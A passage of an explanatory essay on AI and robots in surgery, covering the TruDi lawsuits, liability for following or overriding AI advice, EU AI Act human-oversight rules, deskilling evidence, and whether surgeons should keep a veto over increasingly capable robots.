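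The same surgeon performed both operations. Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees by 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Such payments are common and do not show that he did anything wrong, but a surgeon who advises a maker is less independent when judging its product. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

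Fernihough also alleges in the suit that this surgeon warned Acclarent about unresolved problems before it added AI, and that the company aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents secret. Without them, the 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because it could refer to very different measures, such as the share of an artery's outline that the software finds or the share of operations in which it shows an instrument correctly. If the surgeon did give the warning, it could hurt Acclarent by showing that the company knew of a risk, but it would also raise the question of why he relied on the display.

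Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. The FDA's recall notice partly explains this position, because it links the system to an application by Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company. However, the notice also lists Acclarent under the heading for the recalling firm or manufacturer.

Ralph had difficulty getting information about the AI. Before suing, she asked a Texas court to make Acclarent answer questions under oath and hand over documents. She wanted to know whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or the device. Her lawyer said that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery" and that the nerve monitoring seemed to have worked.

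The trial court granted her request, but an appeals court reversed the decision in June 2024, two weeks before her time to sue Acclarent ran out. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote that Ralph had not explained why she needed the answers before suing, and that she already had evidence of a possible defect. Yeary (2024), on a blog about defending drug and device companies, welcomed the ruling and argued that claimants should commit to a lawsuit before they see a company's files.

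The ruling did not decide whether TruDi was defective. Ralph then sued, and both cases were still pending in February 2026. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Worth that month told the parties in an AI surgery case to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves. The description matches Fernihough's case. No court appears to have ruled on whether the AI contributed to either stroke.

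### Who may have to pay

A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence generally has to prove that the surgeon owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful surgeon, and thereby caused the injury. Using AI does not change these elements. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when the AI only advises. Liability is separate from moral blame, since a court may order someone who did little wrong to pay.

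The maker can be liable if the product was defective or came with inadequate warnings. In many American states, the patient can sue under strict liability, and must then prove a defect but not carelessness. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that courts have hesitated to treat stand-alone software as a product, while patients' lawyers increasingly argue that AI inside a device is one. A navigation system or a robot is plainly a product, so its maker is less able to argue otherwise than a company that sells only software.

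A hospital may be liable for the conduct of surgeons it employs and for its own failures in buying, maintaining or updating equipment, or in training staff. A hospital that received the 2023 recall notice and kept using the curette with the old software would have trouble defending itself.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon follows it and the patient is injured | Probably nobody, unless the surgeon carried it out badly | The surgeon, if a careful colleague would have noticed; the maker, if a defect caused the error; the hospital, if it skipped an update or training |
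| The surgeon rejects it and the patient is injured | The surgeon, if a careful colleague would have followed it | The surgeon, if the alternative was also careless |

More than one party can be liable for the same injury. The case in the upper right cell is the hardest because the maker will say that the surgeon should have checked the display, and the surgeon will say that nobody could have seen the error. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) uses TruDi as an example of this unresolved problem.

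If an AI tool becomes part of normal care, a surgeon could be negligent just for ignoring it.

American cases can also depend on how the patient's lawyer frames the claim. In July 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed some claims against the maker of a robotic navigation system but let the patient continue his suit even though he had not cited the state's product liability law, according to Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026).

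### Do jurors punish doctors for overriding AI?

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The versions differed in whether an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and whether the doctor accepted or rejected its advice.

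Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The patient had ovarian cancer, and the decision was about a dose of chemotherapy. The participants included German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

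| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' scores, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

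In the American data, doctors who followed the AI's advice scored 0.42 higher than those who went against it, whichever dose they gave. The scores were 5.45 and 5.03 for the standard dose, and 5.16 and 4.74 for the nonstandard dose. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 0.29 higher than those who gave the nonstandard dose, both when they followed the AI and when they went against it.

This explains when overriding the AI puts a doctor at a disadvantage. A doctor who rejects a standard recommendation loses both advantages, 0.71 in total. If the recommendation is nonstandard, the doctor loses 0.42 for rejecting it but regains 0.29 for giving standard care, a net loss of only 0.13 that could easily be chance. The two German groups showed the same broad pattern, but less clearly.

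This is partly reassuring for surgeons. A cutting line across the bile duct departs from standard care, so customary practice would support a surgeon who rejects it. The surgeon most exposed to liability is one who rejects a conventional implant plan because the patient's anatomy seems to call for something else. Making that judgment is one of the main reasons for having a surgeon review the plan.

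Even the least popular decision had an average rating above the middle of the scale, so most participants thought it fairly reasonable. Participants rated the decisions but did not deliver verdicts. The analysis included only 1,202 of 2,291 Americans and 248 of 387 German doctors, and many of the others were excluded for failing attention checks. Participants also judged a choice of dose, which a doctor can think over, whereas surgeons sometimes have only seconds to decide.

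Studies of radiologists come closer to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged two cases of a missed abnormality. These were the results when the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
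| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with the AI when it was right hurt the radiologist much more than making the same mistake as the AI helped. Telling people the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, presumably by reminding them that such software fails. A hospital that records its software's errors would therefore have something useful to show a jury when a surgeon has disagreed with the software.

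The way doctors use AI may also affect whether they are held liable. The 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* also read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. People sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice with AI assistance instead of once, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) puts the difference at almost 50 per cent. A surgeon who records an independent judgement before seeing the software's might gain similar protection, although nobody appears to have tested this.

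Doctors in these experiments are punished for overriding good or conventional advice and gain little by overriding unconventional advice. The experiments leave out the most valuable kind of override, where the surgeon rejects a wrong recommendation and the patient is fine, because that patient has no reason to sue. A surgeon thinking about lawsuits will therefore hear only about bad overrides. Surgeons in the gallbladder experiment accepted most of the wrong cutting lines even without legal risk, and fear of a jury could make them accept more.

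### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses override before anyone is injured. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
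- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A control that froze a robot's arms while they held an artery would arguably fail the "safe state" requirement. The word "reverse" is harder to apply, because a surgeon can undo a change to a plan but not a cut.

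A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. So adding a button does not meet the Act's aims if the hospital assigns oversight to a surgeon who has never practised a takeover.

The duty to keep users aware of automation bias is the weakest of the five if makers read it narrowly, because a paragraph in the manual might then satisfy it. Even physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI reasoned worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could take this to mean that the maker must show how many planted errors surgeons catch, but the article sets no such test or pass mark.

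### Which robots it covers, and when

The EU AI Act treats an AI system in a medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent assessor, known as a notified body, to approve the device. This covers most surgical robots with learned software. The Act is meant to work alongside device law, so a maker can put the evidence for both laws in one file and have one body assess it.

A robot without learned software may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A robot that mills bone by itself according to a fixed program could therefore be exempt from Article 14, even though an overlay that merely colours a nerve would be subject to it. The milling robot must still comply with device law, which requires makers to reduce the risk of user error but has no comparable list of powers for the person in charge.

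These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, move it to 2 August 2028. A robot already on sale by then comes under the rules only if its maker significantly changes the design.

Article 14 might never bind these makers directly. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Lawmakers would instead write similar requirements into device law. Supporters can point to the cost of complying with two overlapping laws, but the explicit duties on override could become vaguer.

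The AI Act also does not decide who compensates an injured patient. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. A patient in Ralph's position would still have to bring a claim, but the company would find it harder to withhold evidence about how its AI works.

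### American rules and the robot safety standard

US device law has no general equivalent of Article 14. Makers bring most surgical robots and navigation systems to market by persuading the FDA that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA (2023) cleared a later version of TruDi as a Class II device, the middle of three risk classes. The regulation expert Alexander Everhart told Reuters that makers of AI devices often meet the rules by citing older devices without AI, and most do not have to test theirs on patients.

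That comparison can miss how a change like TruDi's affects the way surgeons work. An old and a new navigation system may track instruments equally well on a test bench, but surgeons may rely more on the new one because it labels the anatomy for them. Detecting that difference would require a test with surgeons.

The FDA considers instructions, training and how people use a device, and it asks makers about several of these in its September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots, though guidance is not binding. The closest American law comes to the idea of override is an exemption for some software that advises doctors. This software is not regulated as a device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the FDA still regulates most surgical AI.

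The route to market also affects lawsuits, because a maker is more exposed to them when its device had a lighter review before sale. Ralph's lawyer feared that federal law would block her claim. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed suits over a device cleared as equivalent to an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked many suits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review.

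IEC 80601-2-77 is the international safety standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. It supplements the general standard for electrical medical equipment with requirements for basic safety and essential performance, meaning functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, such as holding an instrument still. The standard does not cover TruDi, because TruDi does not move anything.

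The standard and Article 14 deal with different failures. The standard covers a robot arm that drifts when the surgeon lets go, but a robot could satisfy it completely and still move smoothly and precisely to the wrong place because the surgeon approved a bad registration. Other standards require makers to study use errors, but none of these rules sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that surgeons must catch.

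### Authority without awareness

To override an AI recommendation, a surgeon needs more than a button and the legal right to press it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for judging whether human oversight can work. The person overseeing the AI needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, as well as awareness of the situation. If several people share the task, they have to coordinate, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Its developers have applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis, but not to surgery, and have not shown that using it reduces harm.

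It separates problems that the word "override" groups together. The table applies it to TruDi and to the experimental kidney robot that waits for approval before each cut.

| Condition | Surgeon using TruDi | Supervisor of the kidney robot |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Complete, since only the surgeon moves the instrument | Complete, since no cut starts without approval |
| Skill | Must know the anatomy and how to test the display | Must judge the planned cut and be able to finish by hand |
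| Willingness | Could suffer if juries blame surgeons who reject AI | Apparently good, with 20 new plans over 77 cuts |
| Awareness | Poor if the display is wrong and nothing else reveals it | Good for large errors, poor for small ones near a hidden tumour |
| Feasibility | Easy before an injury, too late once an artery tears | Easy before a cut, perhaps a second during one |

If the lawsuits are right, the surgeon had every power that Article 14 lists but did not know he needed to use them. A better stop button would not have helped, but a second, independent measurement of the instrument's position might have, because it could have revealed a disagreement before the injury.

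Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. This is the main objection to relying on the surgeon to guard against every software fault. The maker replies that surgeons are trained to doubt their instruments and should keep doing so even when a screen looks convincing. That is fair when a careful check would have exposed the error, but if it would not have, holding the surgeon liable does not make the next operation safer.

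The framework also distinguishes oversight of a single output from oversight of the system over time, and a surgeon is poorly placed to do the second. One surgeon may see a curette shown in the wrong place once and blame the registration. A maker or regulator with reports from many hospitals can see that the error occurs with one instrument and one software version. But Reuters found that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for assessing such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A surgeon who notices the discrepancy and works around it protects that patient, but other hospitals will learn of the fault only if someone reports it and someone at the company or the agency has time to read the report.

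## How responsibility and skill shift as robots do more

Fair blame for an injury depends on what each person could control and could have known, whatever a court orders. Both change as the robot does more, so fair blame can change even when the injury is the same.

Suppose a patient's main bile duct is cut during gallbladder removal. The surgeon may have followed a cutting line on the screen, approved a plan that a robot then carried out, or watched a robot like SRT-H choose and perform each step. Only the cutting line is close to clinical use, and no robot yet cuts near a patient's bile duct by itself.

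| | Surgeon judges a suggestion | Surgeon approves a plan | Surgeon supervises a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the decisive choice? | The surgeon, by cutting | The software, which labelled the tubes, and the surgeon, who accepted the labels | The robot, which picked the tube, although the surgeon had chosen to use it on this patient |
| What could the surgeon have known? | Whatever the tissue or a further test would show | What the images showed at the time, but not how the tissue would move later | The robot's general failure rate, but perhaps not its target until the tool moved |
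| What blame is fair? | Mostly the surgeon's, if a careful colleague would have recognised the duct | Shared if the label was visibly wrong; the maker's if the tissue moved and the robot carried on regardless | The surgeon's for choosing an unsuitable patient or not watching; otherwise the maker's, the hospital's or nobody's |

Even when the software only makes a suggestion, the surgeon's blame depends on what it recommended. Before cutting, surgeons try to clear the tissue until they can see that only two tubes enter the gallbladder, which they call the critical view of safety. Some software can assess from the video whether they have achieved this view. In *The digital scalpel*, O'Keeffe (2026) imagines two operations that end in a bile duct injury. In one, the surgeon carries on after the AI classifies the view as unsafe and recommends open surgery. In the other, the surgeon proceeds after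 the AI classifies the view as safe. O'Keeffe considers the legal and ethical questions unsettled, but holds that the surgeon who acts is responsible in both cases.

The two surgeons may be equally responsible without being equally at fault. Suppose only one in ten of the software's warnings is right. A surgeon who ignores them will be right nine times out of ten, but a 10 per cent chance of cutting the main duct is far too high to accept without another check, such as using a fluorescent dye to show the ducts under near-infrared light. The surgeon is therefore at fault for continuing without checking, not for disagreeing with the AI.

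A surgeon who believes a false reassurance from the AI is easier to excuse, at least in a routine case. In a series of planned operations that O'Keeffe describes, the AI agreed with expert assessors every time. But researchers have tested these systems least on inflamed gallbladders, which account for most bile duct injuries. A surgeon who relies on the software in those cases is taking a bigger risk, and a maker that did not mention the gap in testing shares the blame.

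O'Keeffe's rule is less helpful when a robot makes the cut, because the surgeon may have only started the robot. It is fair to hold the surgeon responsible for that decision and for paying attention, but not for failing to stop a movement that was over before a person could react.

### The responsibility gap

If the surgeon chose the patient well and watched closely, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the cut. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines make such cases unavoidable:

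1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator how it will behave. Operators who use it as described take on control and responsibility. If it behaves differently, the maker is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules with experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
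4. It would therefore be unjust to blame either of them. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. By the same reasoning, a robot's engineers could say they never programmed it to cut the main duct, and the surgeon could say they had no way to predict the cut from the manual.

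Most surgical software does not fit the third step. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (*Frontiers in Science*, 2026) notes that the vast majority of FDA-approved AI software has fixed parameters and needs a new review if they change. Makers can therefore test the exact version that surgeons will use. They still can't predict every output, because a neural network does not store its knowledge as readable rules, but they can estimate how often the software fails and in which patients. That is enough to make them answerable for the risk. A maker who knows that a robot struggles with unusual ducts, and sells it without a warning, is at fault even if no engineer could have foreseen this particular cut. Matthias allows in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for failing to advertise such dangers.

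A smaller gap in responsibility remains. If the maker tested the robot properly and disclosed its failure rate, the hospital trained its staff, and the patient agreed to the risk, there may be nobody to blame when the robot cuts the duct. The same is true of some complications of ordinary surgery, and society already spreads the cost of such accidents through insurance and taxation. The new difficulty is explaining the injury to the patient. A surgeon can say "I mistook one duct for the other", whereas a maker may only be able to show what the robot's cameras recorded and what the robot did next.

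Matthias also rejects the idea of having a human expert check every output. The machines he has in mind are for places without experts, and he writes that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That is wrong for a robot that cuts more precisely than the surgeon supervising it, but the objection is stronger for robots meant to relieve a shortage of surgeons. If a hospital has one surgeon watch four robots, the hospital is largely to blame for mistakes that surgeon could not see.

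### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

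In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core. The operators thought there was too much water, so they overrode the safety system and shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, and the poor design of the control room got much less attention.

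An injury caused by a surgical robot could provoke the same reaction. The recording would show a surgeon sitting beside a stop button without pressing it. Viewers would know which movement was about to injure the patient, but the surgeon would not have known at the time.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey that asked members of the American public and physicians who was responsible when care involving AI went wrong. The results suggest that people hold the clinician responsible first.

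| Held responsible | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| The software's vendor | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| The healthcare organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently blame more than one party. The survey does not show that respondents were wrong to blame clinicians, who often make the final decision. It included no question about a robot acting by itself.

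Surgeons deserve less sympathy than the plant operators did, because they choose which patients to treat with the robot, they can refuse to use it, and patients rely on their judgement. If surgeons could always blame the machine, careless ones would escape responsibility. The cardiothoracic review addresses this by dividing the duties. The surgeon must judge whether the system's output applies to this patient, recognise when the system is failing and rescue the patient. Manufacturers are responsible for design and testing, and hospitals for local checks and monitoring.

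This division makes sense because blame can only make people more careful about things they can affect. Surgeons may well choose patients more carefully if they are held responsible for those choices, but blaming them for a cut that took half a second will not make them react faster.

Operators do not always take the blame, either. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Lawsuits and press reports focused on the machine and its maker. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had established the fault. Hospitals could therefore secure a robot's recordings and software logs before anyone assigns blame.

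### When is human control meaningful?

One way to avoid unfair blame is to make sure the person in charge really has control. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) takes this idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 had argued that a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is not exercising meaningful control. Neither would a surgeon who taps "approve" before every clip without the time or the grounds to judge it.

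Ficuciello and colleagues propose that the surgeon's duties depend on what the robot does, how it does it and where in the body it works. The surgeon must be able to override a virtual boundary that resists the tool, and needs enough time and information to decide whether to do so. The surgeon should check a boundary more often if it was set by machine learning than if it was drawn by hand. Supervising STAR on bowel is more demanding than supervising ROBODOC on bone, because bowel moves with breathing and blood flow while bone is rigid.

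By this standard, the surgeon in the bile duct example had meaningful control over the cutting line and possibly over the plan. With the supervised robot, the surgeon's control depends on whether the robot displays its next step, such as "cut the left tube," and waits for the surgeon to judge it before cutting.

Time and information may not be enough to give surgeons meaningful control, though. The surgeons in the gallbladder experiment reviewed still frames, without the pressure of a live operation, and accepted 61 per cent of the wrong lines. A hospital that wants to know whether its surgeons have meaningful control would have to measure how many errors they catch.

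Ficuciello and colleagues observe that surgeons can take over from most of today's robots if something goes wrong. This may not be true of automated microsurgery, such as joining tiny vessels or placing a needle in a vein of the retina. One reason to automate this work is that it is at or beyond the limit of what human hands can do, so a supervising surgeon could stop the robot but might be unable to finish the operation.

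More human control is not always better for the patient. Ficuciello and colleagues accept that surgeons may have to give up control in some emergencies, and *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) also describes a possible conflict between preserving control and doing what is medically best.

### The colonoscopy study

Meaningful control also requires a surgeon who can still do the work. The best-known evidence that AI might erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without the AI.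 The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after.

They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the change | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the change | 648 | 22.4% |
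| With AI, after the change | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI still predicted lower detection in an analysis that also included the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News*, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

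The main weakness is that patients were randomly assigned to AI or no AI after the change, but not to the periods before and after it. Anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

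The last row of the table gives some support to these explanations. If the AI helped, and the doctors and patients were otherwise the same, detection with AI should have been above 28.4 per cent, but it was 25.3 per cent. Either the doctors became so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or something else lowered detection in both groups. The difference could also be chance, so this is only a reason for doubt.

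Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised 2,000 times. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth, and searched less actively when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues write of an effect on behaviour. The distinction matters for surgery because a reminder might restore attention, whereas lost skill needs retraining.

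The study is most relevant to software that highlights anatomy on a surgeon's screen, since that also does part of the looking. It is less informative about manual skill, because the doctors handled the instrument themselves whether the AI was on or off. They also kept practising without AI throughout the study. A surgeon whose robot removes every routine gallbladder would get no such practice, so the loss could be greater, but this is a prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* calls it plausible that AI erodes manual skill in heart surgery but concludes that nobody has yet established this.

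The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a warning about that kind of loss. The plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They had over four minutes to recover from a stall, which requires lowering the nose, but one of them kept raising it. Elish notes that the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and that lack of manual skill is one suggested cause. Confusing alarms and controls that did not show each pilot what the other was doing also contributed, so the crash is not clear evidence of skill loss.

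### Practising without the machine

The cardiac review suggests testing whether surgeons are becoming dependent on AI by removing the guidance and seeing whether their performance declines. It also recommends simulations in which navigation fails, data are corrupted, the software gives a wrong prompt or the surgeon has to switch to open surgery. These would let surgeons practice for the rare events in which they would have to take over.

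Vaishya and Vaish are more worried about trainees, who may never acquire the skill. A resident who always sees the AI's plan for a broken bone may become good at verifying plans without learning to make one. They propose periodic "AI-off" assessments in which trainees diagnose and plan alone. Trainees would then compare their answer with the AI's and explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. Examiners would judge the reasoning, so a trainee who disagreed with the AI for a good reason could score higher than one who agreed without understanding why.

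These proposals are sensible but lack evidence that they preserve a surgeon's ability to rescue a real operation. They also mostly test judgement, while a surgeon taking over from a robot needs manual skill as well. The most realistic practice is to operate on patients without the robot, but this becomes harder to justify as the robot improves. Suppose a robot injures the bile duct in 1 operation in 1,000 and a surgeon does so in 3 in 1,000. A surgeon who does 30 operations a year by hand to stay in practice would cause 0.06 extra injuries a year, or about one every 17 years. That risk may be justified if the practice lets the surgeon save other patients, but the patients who bear it would have to know about it and agree. There is no reason to ask patients to accept it if simulators preserve the skill equally well.

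### If the robot becomes the better surgeon

Commenting on the colonoscopy study, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up one side of this question as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the other as the danger that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. If a robot eventually got better results than surgeons, overriding it might harm patients.

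Current position papers assume that the surgeon stays in charge. The *Frontiers in Science* article expects AI to outperform surgeons at predicting what will happen during an operation, but gives three reasons why surgeons are unlikely to rely on it alone:

- **Liability would be unclear.** This is a reason to change the law, not evidence that patients do better when a surgeon decides.
- **AI will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and new procedures.** This supports an override in those situations, but not necessarily in a routine gallbladder removal.
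- **Surgeons usually understand the situation best.** This is a strong reason today, but it will weaken if robots gain better sensors and access to the patient's full history.

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* proposes that the AI offer several options, each with its chance of success, and that the surgeon select, modify and carry out one of them. But it also cites evidence that people working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two would alone, especially at making decisions. If the AI were the better of the two, the surgeon's changes could make the result worse.

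In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, Jacobs (2026) calls for standards and clear accountability before accidents compel action. His viewpoint appeared in the *Bulletin* of the American College of Surgeons but does not represent the College's position. He writes that robot-assisted surgery has already reached level 4 autonomy, although none of the FDA-cleared robots counted up to 2023 were at that level. The autonomous gallbladder removal he mentions appears to be the SRT-H experiment, in which a robot performed part of the operation on pig organs. A robot that outperforms surgeons is therefore still hypothetical, at least for soft tissue.

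If a strongly validated system did exist, surgeons should need a reason to override it. The cardiothoracic review argues that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores such a system without a good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it blindly, and it recommends that surgeons record why they departed from the AI's advice. They should do this after the operation, because a surgeon who has to justify a stop beforehand may stop too late. Hospitals should also review some of the cases in which the surgeon agreed with the robot, because if only disagreement creates paperwork, surgeons will have another reason to go along with it.

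Whether to keep the override at all depends on how many injuries it prevents and how many it causes. Let e be the share of operations in which the robot would seriously injure the patient if left alone, and c the share of those injuries that the surgeon prevents. Let f be the share of the other operations in which the surgeon intervenes needlessly, and h the chance that doing so causes a serious injury. The override makes surgery safer if:

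e × c > (1 − e) × f × h

As a robot improves, a surgeon's overrides can start to do more harm than good, even if the surgeon remains just as competent. Suppose the robot would injure 20 patients in 10,000 if left alone, and the surgeon prevents half of those injuries. The surgeon also intervenes needlessly in 5 per cent of the other operations, and 1 per cent of those interventions injure the patient. The overrides then prevent ten injuries and cause about five. If the robot improves until it would injure only two patients in 10,000, and the surgeon behaves as before, the overrides prevent one injury and still cause about five.

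#### The case for keeping a human veto

A robot with better average results than surgeons may still do worse for some patients. It might outperform surgeons at removing routine gallbladders but do badly on inflamed ones, where the surgeon's veto would prevent the most bile duct injuries. A software fault can also affect patients in every hospital that uses the same version, while one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. Jacobs warns of cyberattacks, and a hospital would need some way to stop a robot that an attacker controlled. Patients also want a surgeon in charge, and a robot's better results would not alone justify ignoring their wishes.

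To justify letting surgeons override the robot, hospitals would need to show that overrides prevent more injuries than they cause, and in which kinds of patient. They would have to record every override, what the robot was about to do and how the patient fared. But once a surgeon intervenes, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Software that logged the robot's next planned movement would help, because independent surgeons could then judge that movement without knowing the outcome.

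#### The case for limiting it

The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by switching off pumps that were working correctly. Airbus designed its aircraft to guard against this kind of error, so in normal flight the computer blocks commands that would make the plane stall. A surgical robot could similarly stop a surgeon from pulling away a tool that was halfway through sealing an artery. Ficuciello and colleagues go further and would give the robot unconditional control of a task in some emergencies.

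Limiting the surgeon's override is easier to defend than abolishing it. The surgeon could still decide whether to start, pause the robot at a safe point or abandon the operation, but could not interrupt a short movement that was more dangerous to stop than to finish. If the robot detected a fault, it would have to let the surgeon interrupt even those movements. The surgeon could then have full control in an emergency with little recent practice, like the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

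To get this evidence, researchers would have to compare the same robot with a full override and with a limited one, starting in simulators and on animals. A trial in patients would need about 23,500 operations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in bile duct injuries from 2 to 1 per 1,000. Researchers would also have to follow the patients afterwards because, as Jacobs notes, these systems track every movement of the robot but not complications after surgery. A good result in gallbladder surgery would not justify the same limit on the override in another operation, or necessarily in a later version of the software.

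Limiting the surgeon's ability to override the robot would also change who is responsible. If the maker designs a robot that does not respond to the surgeon's commands for three seconds while it closes a clip, the surgeon cannot fairly be blamed for what it does during that time. A maker unwilling to accept that responsibility should let the surgeon intervene.
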